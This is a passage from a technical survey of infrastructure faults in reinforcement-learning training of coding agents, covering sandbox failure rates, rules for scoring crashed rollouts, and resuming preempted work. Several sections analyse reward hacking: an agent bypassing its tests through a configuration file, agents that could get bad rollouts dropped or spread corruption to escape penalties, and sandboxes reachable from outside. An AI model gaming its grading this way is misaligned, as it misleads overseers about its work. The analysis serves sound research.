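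The engineers later tested an improved version by requesting up to 12,000 small sandboxes at a controlled pace. Kubernetes did not refuse any of the requests, but in the largest test, 174 requests (1.5%) still missed a deadline, either because the sandbox was not ready in time or because the request had waited for ten minutes.

### Losing a whole training job

A fault in the cluster can end many rollouts at once. Yan and colleagues list 41 operational problems in an appendix, and warn that the list is not a representative sample. During an extension of campaign D, operators updated groups of machines while training jobs were running on them, and 27 jobs died. Ten more stalled and were deleted at a 100-minute limit. In another incident, many jobs started together, and 29 died or never got going.

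At its busiest, campaign D had 27 runs with 1,728 rollouts in progress, or 64 per run. If the extension's jobs were similar, the machine updates ended about 1,700 rollouts. That is small compared with the 720,000 rollout sandboxes in campaign D, but it is a much larger share of the rollouts in progress at that moment.

The engineers also estimated that incidents in the four campaigns lost at most 324 to 473 hours of computing time on Nvidia's B200 chips, or roughly 2% of the total of about 21,400 hours. The extension lost up to about 4,850 hours, so the size of the loss depends heavily on whether the count includes the jobs that went badly wrong.

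### Which component fails

According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), failures and timeouts in the text-generation engine made up 56% of the software failures in NVIDIA's reinforcement learning system. Sandboxes and tool calls made up 36%, and other software 8%.

These are shares of failures, not failure rates. The engine would account for 56% of failures whether one rollout in ten failed or one in ten thousand. The figures also cover only software failures, not hardware failures.

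The shares also don't show how many rollouts each component interrupted. A sandbox crash may end one rollout, while an engine crash can affect every rollout the engine was serving. NVIDIA was still working on ways to restart a single engine worker or sandbox without restarting the whole job, and to keep failures from spreading through retries. Without these protections, one fault can end every rollout in progress.

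The engine's large share of failures is plausible because a fault at a random moment would usually hit while the agent was waiting for the engine. In traces sampled from Amazon's campaigns C and D, sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action. Amazon's availability figures count only sandbox failures, so if the engine causes as large a share of failures there as at NVIDIA, the figures leave out more than half of all failures.

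### How small faults add up

A rare fault can affect many rollouts if each rollout gives it many chances to occur. If a fault has probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent opportunities, the chance that it occurs at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a correct patch must pass 30 tests, and each test independently has a 2% chance of failing because of an infrastructure fault, then at least one fault would affect 45.5% of correct rollouts ($1-0.98^{30}\approx0.455$). This percentage is calculated from assumed numbers, not measured.

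The same formula applies to an agent's turns. If each turn has a 0.1% chance of a fault, a 64-turn rollout has a 6.2% chance of at least one fault. Keeping that chance below 2% over 100 turns requires a fault rate of about 0.02% per turn, or one in 5,000. Engineers who see one failure in a thousand commands may reasonably consider their sandbox reliable, even though a noticeable share of their long rollouts contains a failure.

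A fault in one rollout can also affect the rest of its group, because changing one reward shifts every rollout's advantage. If faults hit 7% of rollouts independently, 44% of groups of eight contain at least one affected rollout. At a 2% fault rate, 15% do.

The effect of running many tests is especially relevant to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to write programs that are fast as well as correct. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate test inputs, and the researchers sampled 15 candidate tests from each, for up to 150 new tests. If all 150 tests ran, a 2% fault rate per test would affect 95% of correct programs, and a 0.1% rate would affect 14%.

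Their sandbox seems to have been much more reliable than that. Before adding tests, they had human-written programs that had passed the original tests. In a later comparison covering 257 problems, these programs passed the original tests 99.99% of the time on average. That suggests about one correct program in 10,000 failed on a rerun, and the researchers attribute small differences between reruns to timeouts. They ran these checks while building the dataset, so the rate during training could differ.

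The researchers also found that the sandbox's location affects how long programs take to run. When they ran tests on the same machines as the training job, the speed ranking of unchanged programs moved by an average of 41 percentage points between reruns. With a tight time limit, that much variation could make the same program pass on one run and time out on the next. They switched to a separate group of machines that isolates each program.

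The compounding formula assumes that faults are independent, but Amazon's retries show that they often are not. At the same average rate per turn or test, clustered faults affect fewer rollouts but hit some of them repeatedly. An outage can also affect every rollout in a group, leaving no training signal for the update.

### Why published rates differ so much

Some of the variation reflects how much work a team has already done on its system. The KwaiKAT Team's rate fell from 16% to below 2% after repairs. Early in NVIDIA's project, every machine loaded a 44-gigabyte container image from shared storage when a job started, and some machines stalled for more than 12 minutes or reported errors. Keeping a local copy on each machine mostly fixed the problem.

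Yan and colleagues measured the effect of configuration by sending 10,000 requests at once to agent-sandbox, an open-source program for managing sandboxes. With its default settings, it delivered 1,124 working sandboxes. With retries, it delivered 6,459, and with the requests also spaced out, it delivered all 10,000. They ran most configurations only once, but the differences are large. Earlier versions of Amazon's own service failed similar tests, and one delivered only 4,087 of the 10,000 sandboxes.

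Amazon's service failed to start sandboxes more often in campaigns that created them faster. It created about 6,400 sandboxes per hour in campaign A, 9,400 in B, 16,900 in C and 22,600 in D, and the share of failed starts was 0.3%, 3%, 9% and 30%, respectively. Four campaigns are too few to show that the load caused the failures, and the engineers never established what caused some of the problems in B. All four campaigns also used versions of the service without its current system for spacing out requests, so these rates may not apply now.

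Publication could bias the rates in either direction. Teams have most reason to write about their sandboxes when they have fixed serious trouble or built something they want others to use, and less reason when their sandboxes have always worked. Some teams may also have faults they haven't noticed, as the KwaiKAT Team did while adjusting its learning algorithm.

Careful engineers can miss faults that produce no error message, and published crash counts would not include them. The version of Amazon's control program used in all four campaigns could report a failed command as successful if the reply arrived in two pieces, which could mislead an agent for the rest of its rollout. The engineers could not tell from their records how often this had happened.

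### What the agents could have influenced

Agents could do almost nothing about the most common faults in these reports. They did not choose the images that filled Kuaishou's disks or control Amazon's webhooks or the timing of machine updates. Finishing in fewer turns would reduce an agent's exposure to a steady risk of crashes, but would not help a rollout that couldn't get a sandbox.

NVIDIA's 56% combines engine crashes with timeouts, so it may include some failures that agents could influence. NVIDIA found that a few unusually long generations took up most of the time in each batch of rollouts, so a model that writes shorter replies may be less likely to time out.

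Amazon's engineers also found several faults that an agent's own commands could trigger. If a command opened a block of text and never closed it, the sandbox waited 300 seconds before returning an error. A program that printed output endlessly could use up the sandbox's memory and crash it before the command timed out. After a timeout, processes the agent had started could keep running and jam the sandbox, even though it still passed its health check. The engineers reproduced these faults deliberately and have since fixed most of them, but they did not measure how often the faults occurred in training.

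Agents also had some opportunities to interfere with the training machinery. In earlier versions of Amazon's service, sandboxes accepted commands without a password, and in one check, an unrelated container ran commands in them. Agents in campaigns A and B could also send traffic out of their sandboxes, so an agent might have been able to reach a sandbox that was grading its work. The engineers did not observe this, but they did not audit the campaigns for it.

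One earlier agent tampered with its grading by using a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. The engineers later searched 211,625 rollouts, covering A, B and part of C and D, for similar files. They found ten rewarded patches that contained one, but the file had not changed the result in any of them. This kind of tampering raises the reward for work the agent has already submitted, so it would not have kept a rollout running through a webhook outage or a machine update.

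The table lists the main figures with their denominators. The rates for Amazon's campaigns are failures per start. Where the engineers reported it, brackets show the estimated share of rollouts that still had no sandbox after one retry.

| Source | What the team counted | Out of | Rate | Agent's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KwaiKAT Team | Rollouts with any sandbox-caused failure | A sample of early rollouts | About 16%, later below 2% | Usually none |
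| KwaiKAT Team | Rollouts spoiled by timeouts from full disks | All rollouts | 6–7%, later below 1% | None over the cause |
| KwaiKAT Team | Wrong test results | Samples | 6–7%, later below 1% | None |
| Yan and colleagues, campaign A | Logged sandbox failures | 81,102 starts | 0.27% (0.02%) | Almost none |
| Yan and colleagues, campaign B | Logged sandbox failures | 42,409 starts | 3.0% (0.35%) | Almost none |
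| Yan and colleagues, campaign C | Logged sandbox failures | 453,155 starts | 8.8% (at most 3.3%) | None in nearly all cases, since the agent had not started |
| Yan and colleagues, campaign D | Starts that did not obtain a sandbox | 1,036,028 starts, including retries | 30.5%, or 0.3% in the 27 runs without admission incidents | None, since the agent had not started |
| Yan and colleagues, later scale test | Requests that missed a deadline | 12,000 requests | 1.5% | None |
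| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Failures by component | All software failures in the training system | Engine 56%, sandbox and tools 36%, other 8% (shares, not rates) | Possibly some, through long replies or faulty commands |
| Chambon and colleagues | Known-correct programs that failed their original tests | Programs for 257 problems, averaged by problem | About 0.01% | None, since people wrote these programs |

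## Whether failed rollouts are discarded or scored as failures

A published fault rate says little about exposure unless the developers also explain how they scored the affected rollouts.

They have four main options for a rollout that crashed or ran out of time:

1. Score it 0, the same as a wrong answer.
2. Score it below 0, so that it counts as worse than a wrong answer.
3. Score it 0 and then mask it. The 0 still lowers the group's mean, but the rollout's own actions stay out of the update.
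4. Drop it before scoring, so that it affects neither the update nor the group's mean.

### One crash in a group of eight

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the same bug fix. Four pass and earn 1, three submit patches that fail and earn 0, and the eighth ends when its sandbox crashes. Assume that the system standardizes advantages, as many do, by dividing each one by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

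$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

When every reward is 0 or 1 and $k$ of $n$ rollouts pass, this gives each pass an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ and each failure one of $-\sqrt{k/(n-k)}$.

If the system scores the crash as 0, four of eight rollouts pass, so passes get +1 and failures, including the crash, get −1. The update then discourages whatever the agent was doing before the crash as strongly as it discourages writing a wrong patch.

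If the system drops the crash first, four of the seven remaining rollouts pass. Each pass gets $\sqrt{3/4}\approx+0.87$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{4/3}\approx-1.15$. The crash no longer makes the task look harder than it was, so passes get slightly less credit and real failures get a larger penalty.

If the system scores first and masks afterwards, the passes keep their +1 and the failures their −1, but the crashed rollout's −1 is removed. The seven remaining advantages add up to +1 instead of 0, so on balance the update favors whatever the remaining rollouts did. If crashes are random, this bias averages out over many groups. Otherwise, it favors whatever helped those rollouts avoid a crash, as with SkyRL-Agent's masked rollouts.

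Scoring the crash −0.2 lowers the group's mean to 0.475. Passes then get +0.99, wrong patches −0.90 and the crash −1.28, so the update penalizes the crash about 42% more than a wrong patch.

The treatments differ even more on very easy and very hard tasks:

| Treatment of the crash | Four passes, three failures, one crash | Seven passes, one crash | Seven failures, one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | Pass +1, failure −1, crash −1 | Pass +0.38, crash −2.65 | No signal |
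| Score −0.2 | Pass +0.99, failure −0.90, crash −1.28 | Pass +0.38, crash −2.65 | Failure +0.38, crash −2.65 |
| Score 0, then mask | Pass +1, failure −1 | Pass +0.38 | No signal |
| Drop before scoring | Pass +0.87, failure −1.15 | No signal | No signal |

When the agent has mastered a task, the crash is the only difference between the rollouts. If the system scores it 0, the whole update comes from the crash, and the crashed rollout's advantage is more than twice as large in magnitude as in the mixed group. In the earlier formula for expected reward, the pressure to avoid interruptions also grew as the agent improved.

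On a task that no rollout solves, only the negative score produces a signal. Standardizing the rewards magnifies the small penalty because the rewards in that group hardly vary. A penalty of 0.01 would give the crash the same standardized reward, −2.65, as a penalty of 0.2.

### Sorting faults by cause

Treating every crash alike either penalizes the agent for the server's faults or excuses the agent's own. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a rule meant to avoid both problems. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 90 tasks from AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated phone apps. The agent received a reward of 1 if the final state of the apps passed every test and 0 otherwise. Each group contained 32 rollouts, and the full run used 259,200 rollouts.

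Their system scores a rollout 0 if the agent caused its failure, for example by writing an infinite loop, making a pathological series of calls to the apps, using up its own memory allowance or corrupting only its own copy of the environment. It drops a rollout before scoring if the server caused the failure, for example through a crashed or unresponsive server process, a failed request, corrupted data that spread between rollouts, or a process killed because another rollout on it had used up the memory.

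Dropping rollouts has a cost, since a group gives no signal unless it contains both passes and failures. If each rollout passes with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group of $n$ is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 34% in a group of eight and 81% in a group of 32. Dropping one rollout lowers these chances to 30% and 80%, so it has less effect in large groups.

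Scoring server faults as failures would have distorted the training signal by the end of this run. The average training reward reached 0.997, so about three rollouts in a thousand failed. If server faults had hit 1% of rollouts and the system had scored them 0, more than three-quarters of all zeros would have come from server faults. About 28% of groups would have contained at least one, and in a group with 31 passes, a single server fault would have had an advantage of −5.57.

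Pu and colleagues report that before they stabilized the environment, similar runs leveled off at about 47% of the AppWorld test tasks solved, and that comparable runs reached 73 to 74% afterwards. This gain of about 26 points is larger than the effect of any design choice they tested separately. The largest of those effects was 17.4 points, from splitting each batch of rollouts into two updates.

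The gain doesn't show how much the dropping rule helped, because the team also isolated rollouts from one another, capped each server process's memory and restarted unhealthy processes. They could not separate the benefit of fewer false failures from that of fewer lost rollouts. They did only one training run per design, and the runs before and after the repairs were not a controlled comparison.

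The system's method for attributing faults is also a heuristic. It discards the rollout when it misattributes an agent's fault to the server, which inflates the agent's results, and it gives the agent an undeserved 0 when it misattributes a server fault to the agent. Pu and colleagues know of no way to make the attribution exact when an agent can run arbitrary code inside the environment's own group of processes.

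Under the rule, an agent that corrupts only its own copy of the environment gets 0, but corruption that spreads to other rollouts counts as a server fault. Unless the system traces the corruption back to the rollout that caused it, an agent could do better by spreading it.

If server faults hit 2% of rollouts and the system recognized nine in ten of them, it would still wrongly score 0.2% of all rollouts as 0. Near the end of the AppWorld run, when the real failure rate was about 0.3%, two in five zeros would then come from server faults.

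Sorting faults by cause therefore removes most interruptions from outside causes and keeps those that depend on the agent's behavior, which are the only ones that training can teach it to avoid. On AppWorld, this should teach the agent not to write endless loops or fill up its memory, which is also what its developers want.

Pu and colleagues did not log how many rollouts they dropped, so nobody can calculate how much dropping them could have affected this run. They acknowledge the gap and suggest retraining with every dropped rollout scored as a failure, which would put an upper limit on the effect. They did log failures in the text-generation engine, which aborted no replies during the 90 training steps.

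They also limited interruptions by allowing only 50 turns per rollout in training, compared with 100 in the final tests, because longer rollouts have more chances to end in a fault or a cut-off. The higher test limits, which also allowed more text, raised the score on the standard test set from 79.5% to 83.2%.

### Making a crash worse than a wrong answer

Pu and colleagues used a harsher rule when they applied their method to software repair. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task, each limited to 80 turns and 90 minutes. A patch that failed its tests scored 0. A rollout scored −0.2 if it crashed, timed out, produced no patch or produced one that the system could not apply to the code.

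They wanted to distinguish an agent that produced nothing to test from one that produced a wrong patch. They don't make clear whether the system first removed server faults, as it did on AppWorld. If it did, the −0.2 applied only to crashes the system attributed to the agent. Otherwise, an agent on a failing machine was penalized more than an agent that wrote a wrong patch.

This scoring gives an agent more reason to avoid the time limit. In the earlier example, where the agent can submit a patch now or keep improving it, continuing is worthwhile only if the risk of a cut-off is below about 22%. When a cut-off scored 0, the threshold was 29%.

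The penalty matters most on hard tasks. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group fail about 44% of the time. If wrong patches and timeouts both scored 0, such a group would give no signal. With the penalty, a group of 15 wrong patches and one timeout produces an update against the timeout. If the software standardizes advantages, as the AppWorld run did, the timeout's advantage is −3.87.

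An agent can avoid the penalty by submitting any patch that applies, even a useless one. The StarCraft II agent had the opposite incentive. It stalled because a tie scored better than a loss, whereas here failing to submit a patch that applies scores worse than submitting a useless one.

The trained model solved 47.9% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 31.3%. It is unclear whether the −0.2 penalty helped, because Pu and colleagues tested their other design choices one at a time on AppWorld, where the penalty didn't apply.

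### Masking every timeout

*VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software for training models that use tools. In the paper's software-engineering runs, if a rollout times out, hits an error or becomes too long, the system scores it 0 and masks it. The system allows 90 seconds for each interaction with the sandbox, 300 seconds for scoring and 20 minutes for a whole rollout.

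The rule doesn't depend on why the rollout failed. It treats an agent that wrote an endless loop the same as one whose container crashed, and it may mask a rollout even though the agent finished its work, if the tests take more than five minutes. No timeout directly discourages the agent's actions in that rollout. But if the system calculates advantages before masking, each timeout lowers the group's mean and so raises the advantages of the unmasked rollouts, which still affects the agent indirectly.

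SWE-Master's first training run used the same combination of a zero score and a mask before it collapsed. Jiang and colleagues had better results with it, raising the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that Qwen3-8B solved with the same harness from 10.4% to 19.5%. They used a smaller model and different tasks, so the comparison doesn't explain SWE-Master's collapse, but it does suggest that the combination isn't harmful on its own.

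They also found that loading containers from disk was the main bottleneck, and they gave the sandboxes more processors and memory than the tasks needed. If slow disks push a rollout past a limit, the mask protects the agent from a direct penalty, even though the system never determines whether the agent or the infrastructure caused the delay.

### Repairing the group after a drop

Dropping a rollout leaves its group too small for training software that expects a fixed number of rollouts. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one solution. The system records why each unsuccessful rollout failed and drops those that failed because of an environment fault, such as a file-system error or a container crash. If more than half of the group remains, the system copies valid rollouts to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it discards the whole group.

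In the group of eight, seven rollouts survive, so the system copies one of them to fill the group. If it copies a pass, the group has five passes and three failures, with advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29. If it copies a failure, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the crash had been scored as a failure, but the update discourages the copied failure's actions twice and doesn't train on the crashed rollout's actions. Choosing the copy at random adds noise but doesn't favor either result on average.

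If faults hit rollouts independently at the 16% rate in Kuaishou's early sample, about 75% of groups of eight would need a repair, and only about 3% would lose so many rollouts that the system discarded them. An outage that affected many rollouts at once would cause the system to discard a larger share of groups, and training would get no signal from those tasks.

The same system can drop a rollout even when nothing fails. It updates the model while agents are still working, so a long rollout may contain text from several versions of the model. The system masks text from versions that are too old and drops the whole rollout if too little newer text remains. A slow agent is more likely to lose its rollout this way, but the system does not penalize it directly.

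The Upstage team's system collects several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, so that long ones have time to finish. It then sorts the waiting rollouts by length and builds each batch from the whole range. Without these steps, the agent would initially learn mostly from tasks it had finished quickly.

In the last training stage, the Upstage team taught one model to imitate twelve specialist models. This stage had no outcome reward, so a crash could waste computing time but could not lead to a lower reward. Anything the model learned about interruptions would have to come from the specialists, which had been trained earlier with reinforcement learning.

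### Drops that the agent can trigger

*ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained models through two complex agent harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The system excludes a rollout from both the group's statistics and the update if its sandbox fails to start or returns a connection error. It also stops long tasks at a time limit. The grader evaluates whatever is in the workspace at the end, so a rollout that reaches the limit is probably scored on its partial work.

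Their paper describes execution timeouts as infrastructure failures unrelated to the model, but an agent can also cause a timeout by running a slow command. If the system treated such a timeout as a sandbox failure, the agent would avoid the penalty for choosing that command.

Another of their rules depends directly on what the agent does. The training system has no access to the harness's internals, so it records every call to the model and arranges them in a tree. Calls that continue one conversation form a single branch. A new branch appears when the harness retries a request, regenerates a malformed command, summarizes an overlong conversation or starts a helper agent.

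The system discards any rollout with too many branches, on the assumption that the agent was stuck in repeated or failed generation. Song, Bai and colleagues accept losing a small amount of data in return for cleaner updates. But an agent that keeps writing malformed commands can exceed the branch limit, and its worst rollouts are then never penalized. The system also removes individual failed attempts that the harness later replaced, so the update doesn't directly discourage those malformed commands either.

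They fixed one fault that would have looked like the agent's mistake. Some harnesses read a command while the model is still writing it, and a parsing error could cut off a correct command. Their system now waits for the whole reply before reading the command.

After restarting a failed sandbox, a training system must still score, mask or rerun the interrupted rollout. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained an Apple model to operate phones, computers and websites from screenshots, using more than 200 virtual desktops at once. When one failed, the system shut it down and restarted it while the others continued, which limited the damage to a single rollout.

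### The same software, different rules

Developers who use the same training software can treat failed rollouts differently. Pu and colleagues trained their AppWorld agent with verl, a widely used open-source library, and VerlTool extends the same library. One team drops server faults before scoring and scores the agent's own failures 0, while the other masks both. The sample training code for Harbor, described earlier, gives 0 to an attempt that comes back without a score.

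| Training system | Timeouts and other failures the agent causes | Server faults |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | Score 0 | Drop before scoring |
| Pu and colleagues, software repair | Score −0.2 | Unclear |
| Jiang and colleagues, software engineering | Score 0, then mask | Score 0, then mask |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Keep the score, unless the rollout is too stale | Drop, then repair or discard the group |
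| Song, Bai and colleagues | Probably score the partial work, but discard rollouts with too many branches | Drop before scoring |
| SWE-Master, final method | Half credit for a correct patch at a turn or token limit | Mask if the container fails to start |

Most of these rules protect the agent from a direct penalty for server faults, as does Amazon's system, which retries sessions that fail to obtain a sandbox. The rules differ much more on timeouts, with scores ranging from −0.2 to half credit. The difference on timeouts matters more for exposure because an agent can do more about a time limit than about a broken server.

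### Escaping a bad score

An agent that could get its own bad rollouts dropped would avoid the penalty for them. A rollout with exactly the average reward has an advantage of 0, so the update neither encourages nor discourages its actions, and dropping a rollout has the same effect. In the group of eight, dropping a failed rollout is equivalent to giving it the average reward of the others, about 0.57, instead of 0.

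A dropped rollout contributes no actions to the update, so the update doesn't directly reinforce the crash. But the failed rollouts that remain make the agent less likely to carry on and fail, which raises the probability of the alternatives, including crashing. A passing rollout would lose credit if it were dropped, so training would favor a crash only when the agent was likely to fail and had some sign of this, such as its own tests failing.

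As with any avoidance, the agent has to try the action before it can learn to use it. The agent also has no incentive to crash if the system correctly attributes the crash to it and scores it 0, because crashing would then be no better than submitting a wrong patch. If the crash scored −0.2, crashing would be worse.

An agent could easily discover some ways of getting its rollouts dropped by accident. An attribution rule might well count the endless-output crashes that Amazon's engineers reproduced as server failures. In ClawGym II, repeated malformed commands might be enough to get a rollout dropped. VerlTool masks every timeout, so an agent there could get a rollout dropped by working for more than 20 minutes, without misleading the system about the cause.

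No published case seems to show an agent clearly learning to do this. Pu and colleagues name misattributed faults as a risk but report no example of an agent exploiting one. Because they didn't count the rollouts they dropped, they could have missed a gradual rise in that number during training.

SWE-Master's failed training run may be the closest case. Its system masked rollouts in which the agent never submitted a patch, but fully penalized submitted patches that failed the tests. A model learning to avoid bad scores might also keep working until it reached a limit.

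The developers instead blamed a lack of confidence. Some of the cut-off rollouts contained correct code, so the agent was also missing out on rewards by not submitting. The behavior may have begun before reinforcement learning, and VerlTool's agent improved under a similar rule. To tell the explanations apart, the developers would have to train two copies of the same model, masking cut-off rollouts for one and scoring them 0 for the other, and compare how often each failed to submit.

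To check with less compute whether agents are escaping bad scores, developers could test the code in rollouts the system already drops, as SWE-Master did, whenever the agent's files survive a crash. If agents were escaping, dropped rollouts would pass less often than other rollouts of the same task, and the gap would grow during training. A constant gap would be weaker evidence, because long rollouts in which the agent struggles also give ordinary faults more time to occur.

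## Rollouts that are paused, preempted and resumed

Scoring rules matter when a rollout ends early. For a large class of interruptions, many training systems avoid having to score an unfinished rollout by pausing it, saving its work and resuming it later.

A synchronous system waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before it updates the model. One very long rollout can hold up the whole batch while most of the chips sit idle. The problem grew with reasoning models, whose answers can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) puts generation at more than 90% of total reinforcement learning time.

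An asynchronous system generates rollouts and updates the model at the same time, on separate chips. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model this way in 21.9 hours, with a slightly higher test score than a synchronous version of the same system, which took 48.8 hours. But the weights change while some rollouts are still in progress, so the system has to handle the unfinished ones.

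### Partial rollouts and interruptible generation

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, introduced the term "partial rollout", according to *APRIL* (2025). The system gives each rollout a fixed token budget per round. It saves unfinished answers in a buffer and continues them in a later round, after the weights have changed. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits this method with making training practical at a context length of 128,000 tokens.

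AReaL has no fixed budget. Whenever new weights arrive, the text-generation engine stops every answer in progress, loads the weights and continues. The engine keeps a cache of intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reread the whole text before each new token. Because the old weights produced that cache, the engine discards it and rebuilds it by reading the text once with the new weights. It then continues from the last token, and the model gets no message about the interruption. Fu and colleagues found that interrupting answers this way raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

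The 1.5-billion-parameter model's training run made 250 updates in 14.8 hours, or one every 3.6 minutes. If the engine generated 50 tokens per second for each answer, a 32,000-token answer would take about 11 minutes, and updates would interrupt it about three times.

As in the Upstage team's system, a rollout may therefore contain text from several versions of the model. Computing the update requires the probability of each token under the version that generated it. Fu and colleagues prove that, given those probabilities, such a rollout is equivalent to one generated by a single policy. They also changed the update rule so that old rollouts don't hold the model close to an outdated version of itself. When rollouts could be up to four updates old, the model scored 23.3 on a mathematics contest with the ordinary rule and 42.2 with the new one, compared with 42.0 for synchronous training. The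 size of the effect is uncertain, because these results come from single runs and the ordinary rule did better with a limit of eight updates (35.7) than with four.

Mixing versions can make training worse, but it doesn't lower the reward of the rollouts that the engine stopped, so the agent isn't rewarded for avoiding a pause.

### What later systems do with unfinished work

Many recent systems pause and resume rollouts. When *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) has enough completed rollouts for a batch, it pauses the others and updates the model on only the completed ones. *RollVerify* (2026) also checks the saved text before resuming. If the end differs too much from what the updated model would write, the system cuts that part and the updated model continues from what remains. This would be harder with an agent, because commands in the deleted text may already have changed files in the sandbox.

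Resuming is more complicated for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that when the engine reprocesses a paused rollout's text with new weights, it may send the same tokens through different subnetworks. The training software then has to reproduce the routing used when the model generated each part.

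Other systems avoid the interruption. *DORA* (2026) keeps several versions of the model running at once, and its developers used it to train a model with about 500 billion parameters. The system in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each generation worker finish its current small batch before loading new weights.

Some systems discard unfinished work. *SortedRL* (2026) has one mode that saves the generated tokens and another that terminates unfinished answers and returns their prompts to the queue, so the model starts those answers again from scratch. The survey describes a method called DARTS that prunes roughly the longest 5% of rollouts. DORA's developers object to discarding long rollouts because they are often the most valuable for training.

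ERNIE's developers shared the Upstage team's concern about training first on the rollouts that finish quickly. They wait for the longest rollout assigned to each round and meanwhile generate rollouts for later rounds.

### DeepSeek-V4's log of every token

Weight updates are a planned reason to stop a rollout. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes a service that also handles unplanned ones. DeepSeek's scheduler can preempt any running task at any time, and hardware failures are common in a cluster of that size. The service works as follows:

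1. Each time the model writes a token, the service immediately appends it to a log for that answer.
2. When the scheduler preempts the job, the service pauses the engine and saves the cache of every unfinished answer.
3. When the job gets machines again, the service loads the logs and the caches, and the model continues from the next token.
4. If a hardware fault has destroyed the cache, the service rebuilds it by having the model reread the logged tokens.

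The log makes the last step possible because its tokens are a complete record of what the model wrote, while the cache is large and only saves time. The engine can also reread the tokens much faster than it could generate them again, because it can process known text in parallel but has to produce new text one token at a time.

### Why restarting favors short answers

DeepSeek's report calls it mathematically incorrect to delete unfinished answers and generate new ones, because shorter answers are more likely to survive an interruption, so the model would become more prone to writing them.

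Suppose each token carries a 0.01% chance of interruption, and the model writes a 1,000-token answer half the time and a 10,000-token answer the other half. The short answer finishes with probability $0.9999^{1000}\approx0.905$ and the long one with probability $0.9999^{10000}\approx0.368$. The system throws away whatever it interrupts and asks the model for a fresh answer until one finishes. The share of short answers among those that reach training is

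$$\frac{0.5\times0.905}{0.5\times0.905+0.5\times0.368}\approx0.71$$

So an even mix of short and long answers becomes 71% short, even though the reward doesn't favor short answers. Resuming avoids this because every answer eventually finishes. Regenerating the answer with the same random numbers would also work if the engine always gives identical results for identical inputs, but the system would have to generate the lost tokens twice.

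The effect of the skewed mix on the model depends on the update rule. If the rule used raw rewards and every answer were correct, training would reinforce short answers more often because there are more of them, and the model would drift toward brevity. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes that drift. As in the earlier example of the agent choosing between two plans, the average push toward short answers is then proportional to $q(1-q)$ times the difference in reward, where $q$ is now the share of short answers in the training data. If both kinds are equally likely to be correct, the difference is 0 and the mix doesn't matter. If long answers are correct more often, training still favors them, but about 18% more weakly, because $q(1-q)$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.21.

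DeepSeek trained its specialist models with a group-comparison method, so the drift toward short answers may be weaker than its report suggests, but the system would still lose long answers. At the same risk per token, a 50,000-token answer would finish only 0.7% of the time, or about once in 150 attempts, so the model would get almost no practice at work of that length. The same service also supplies the final stage of V4's training, an imitation stage like the Upstage team's, where a skewed mix would mainly affect which texts the model practices on.

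When a rollout is restarted, the interrupted answer receives no score. This differs from the per-step risk discussed earlier, where interrupted rollouts scored 0 and training favored short plans because they earned more reward.

Dropping faulty rollouts can also favor short ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a system that retries failed requests and drops rollouts that run out of retries. It also drops the rest of the group, because long or tool-heavy rollouts fail more often and the remaining ones would give a biased baseline. This keeps comparisons within a group fair, but tasks that need long rollouts lose more groups. If each turn had a 0.1% chance of a fault that retries could not fix, the system would drop about 15% of groups of eight on a 20-turn task and 55% on a 100-turn task.

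### An agent loop that outlives the training job

A log of tokens is enough to restore an answer to a math problem, but not an agent's rollout, because the agent has also changed files, installed software and started programs. In DeepSeek's V4 training, the sandbox stayed alive when the scheduler preempted a job, but the harness, which runs the agent loop, stopped because it was on the preempted machines.

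DeepSeek's sandbox platform recorded every command and its result. After a preemption, the restored loop went through its commands again, and the platform returned the recorded results without running them. If the platform had run them again, a command that adds a line to a file would have added it twice.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a simpler arrangement that DeepSeek adopted with V4.1. The agent loop runs on the sandbox platform, outside the pool of machines that the scheduler can take back. One container holds the harness and its tools, and another manages the rollout. Together they keep the rollout's complete state, so when the training job returns, it reconnects and continues without replay.

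Paused sandboxes would waste a lot of memory, so the training software has the platform suspend them when a job is preempted. The platform freezes all the processes in an ordinary container and moves their memory to disk, while it saves a snapshot of a small virtual machine and shuts it down. The next command wakes the sandbox automatically.

Longer rollouts are more likely to be preempted. Half of DeepSeek's sampled containers lasted at least 17.4 minutes, and 1% lasted more than three hours. If a job were preempted once a day at a random moment, the preemption would interrupt about 1% of 17-minute rollouts and 12.5% of three-hour ones. Huang and colleagues describe preemption as routine, so the real figures could be higher. Their experiments covered image loading, memory use and processor scheduling, but not the link with the training software, so the evidence that rollouts survive preemption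 intact is their account of using the system in production.

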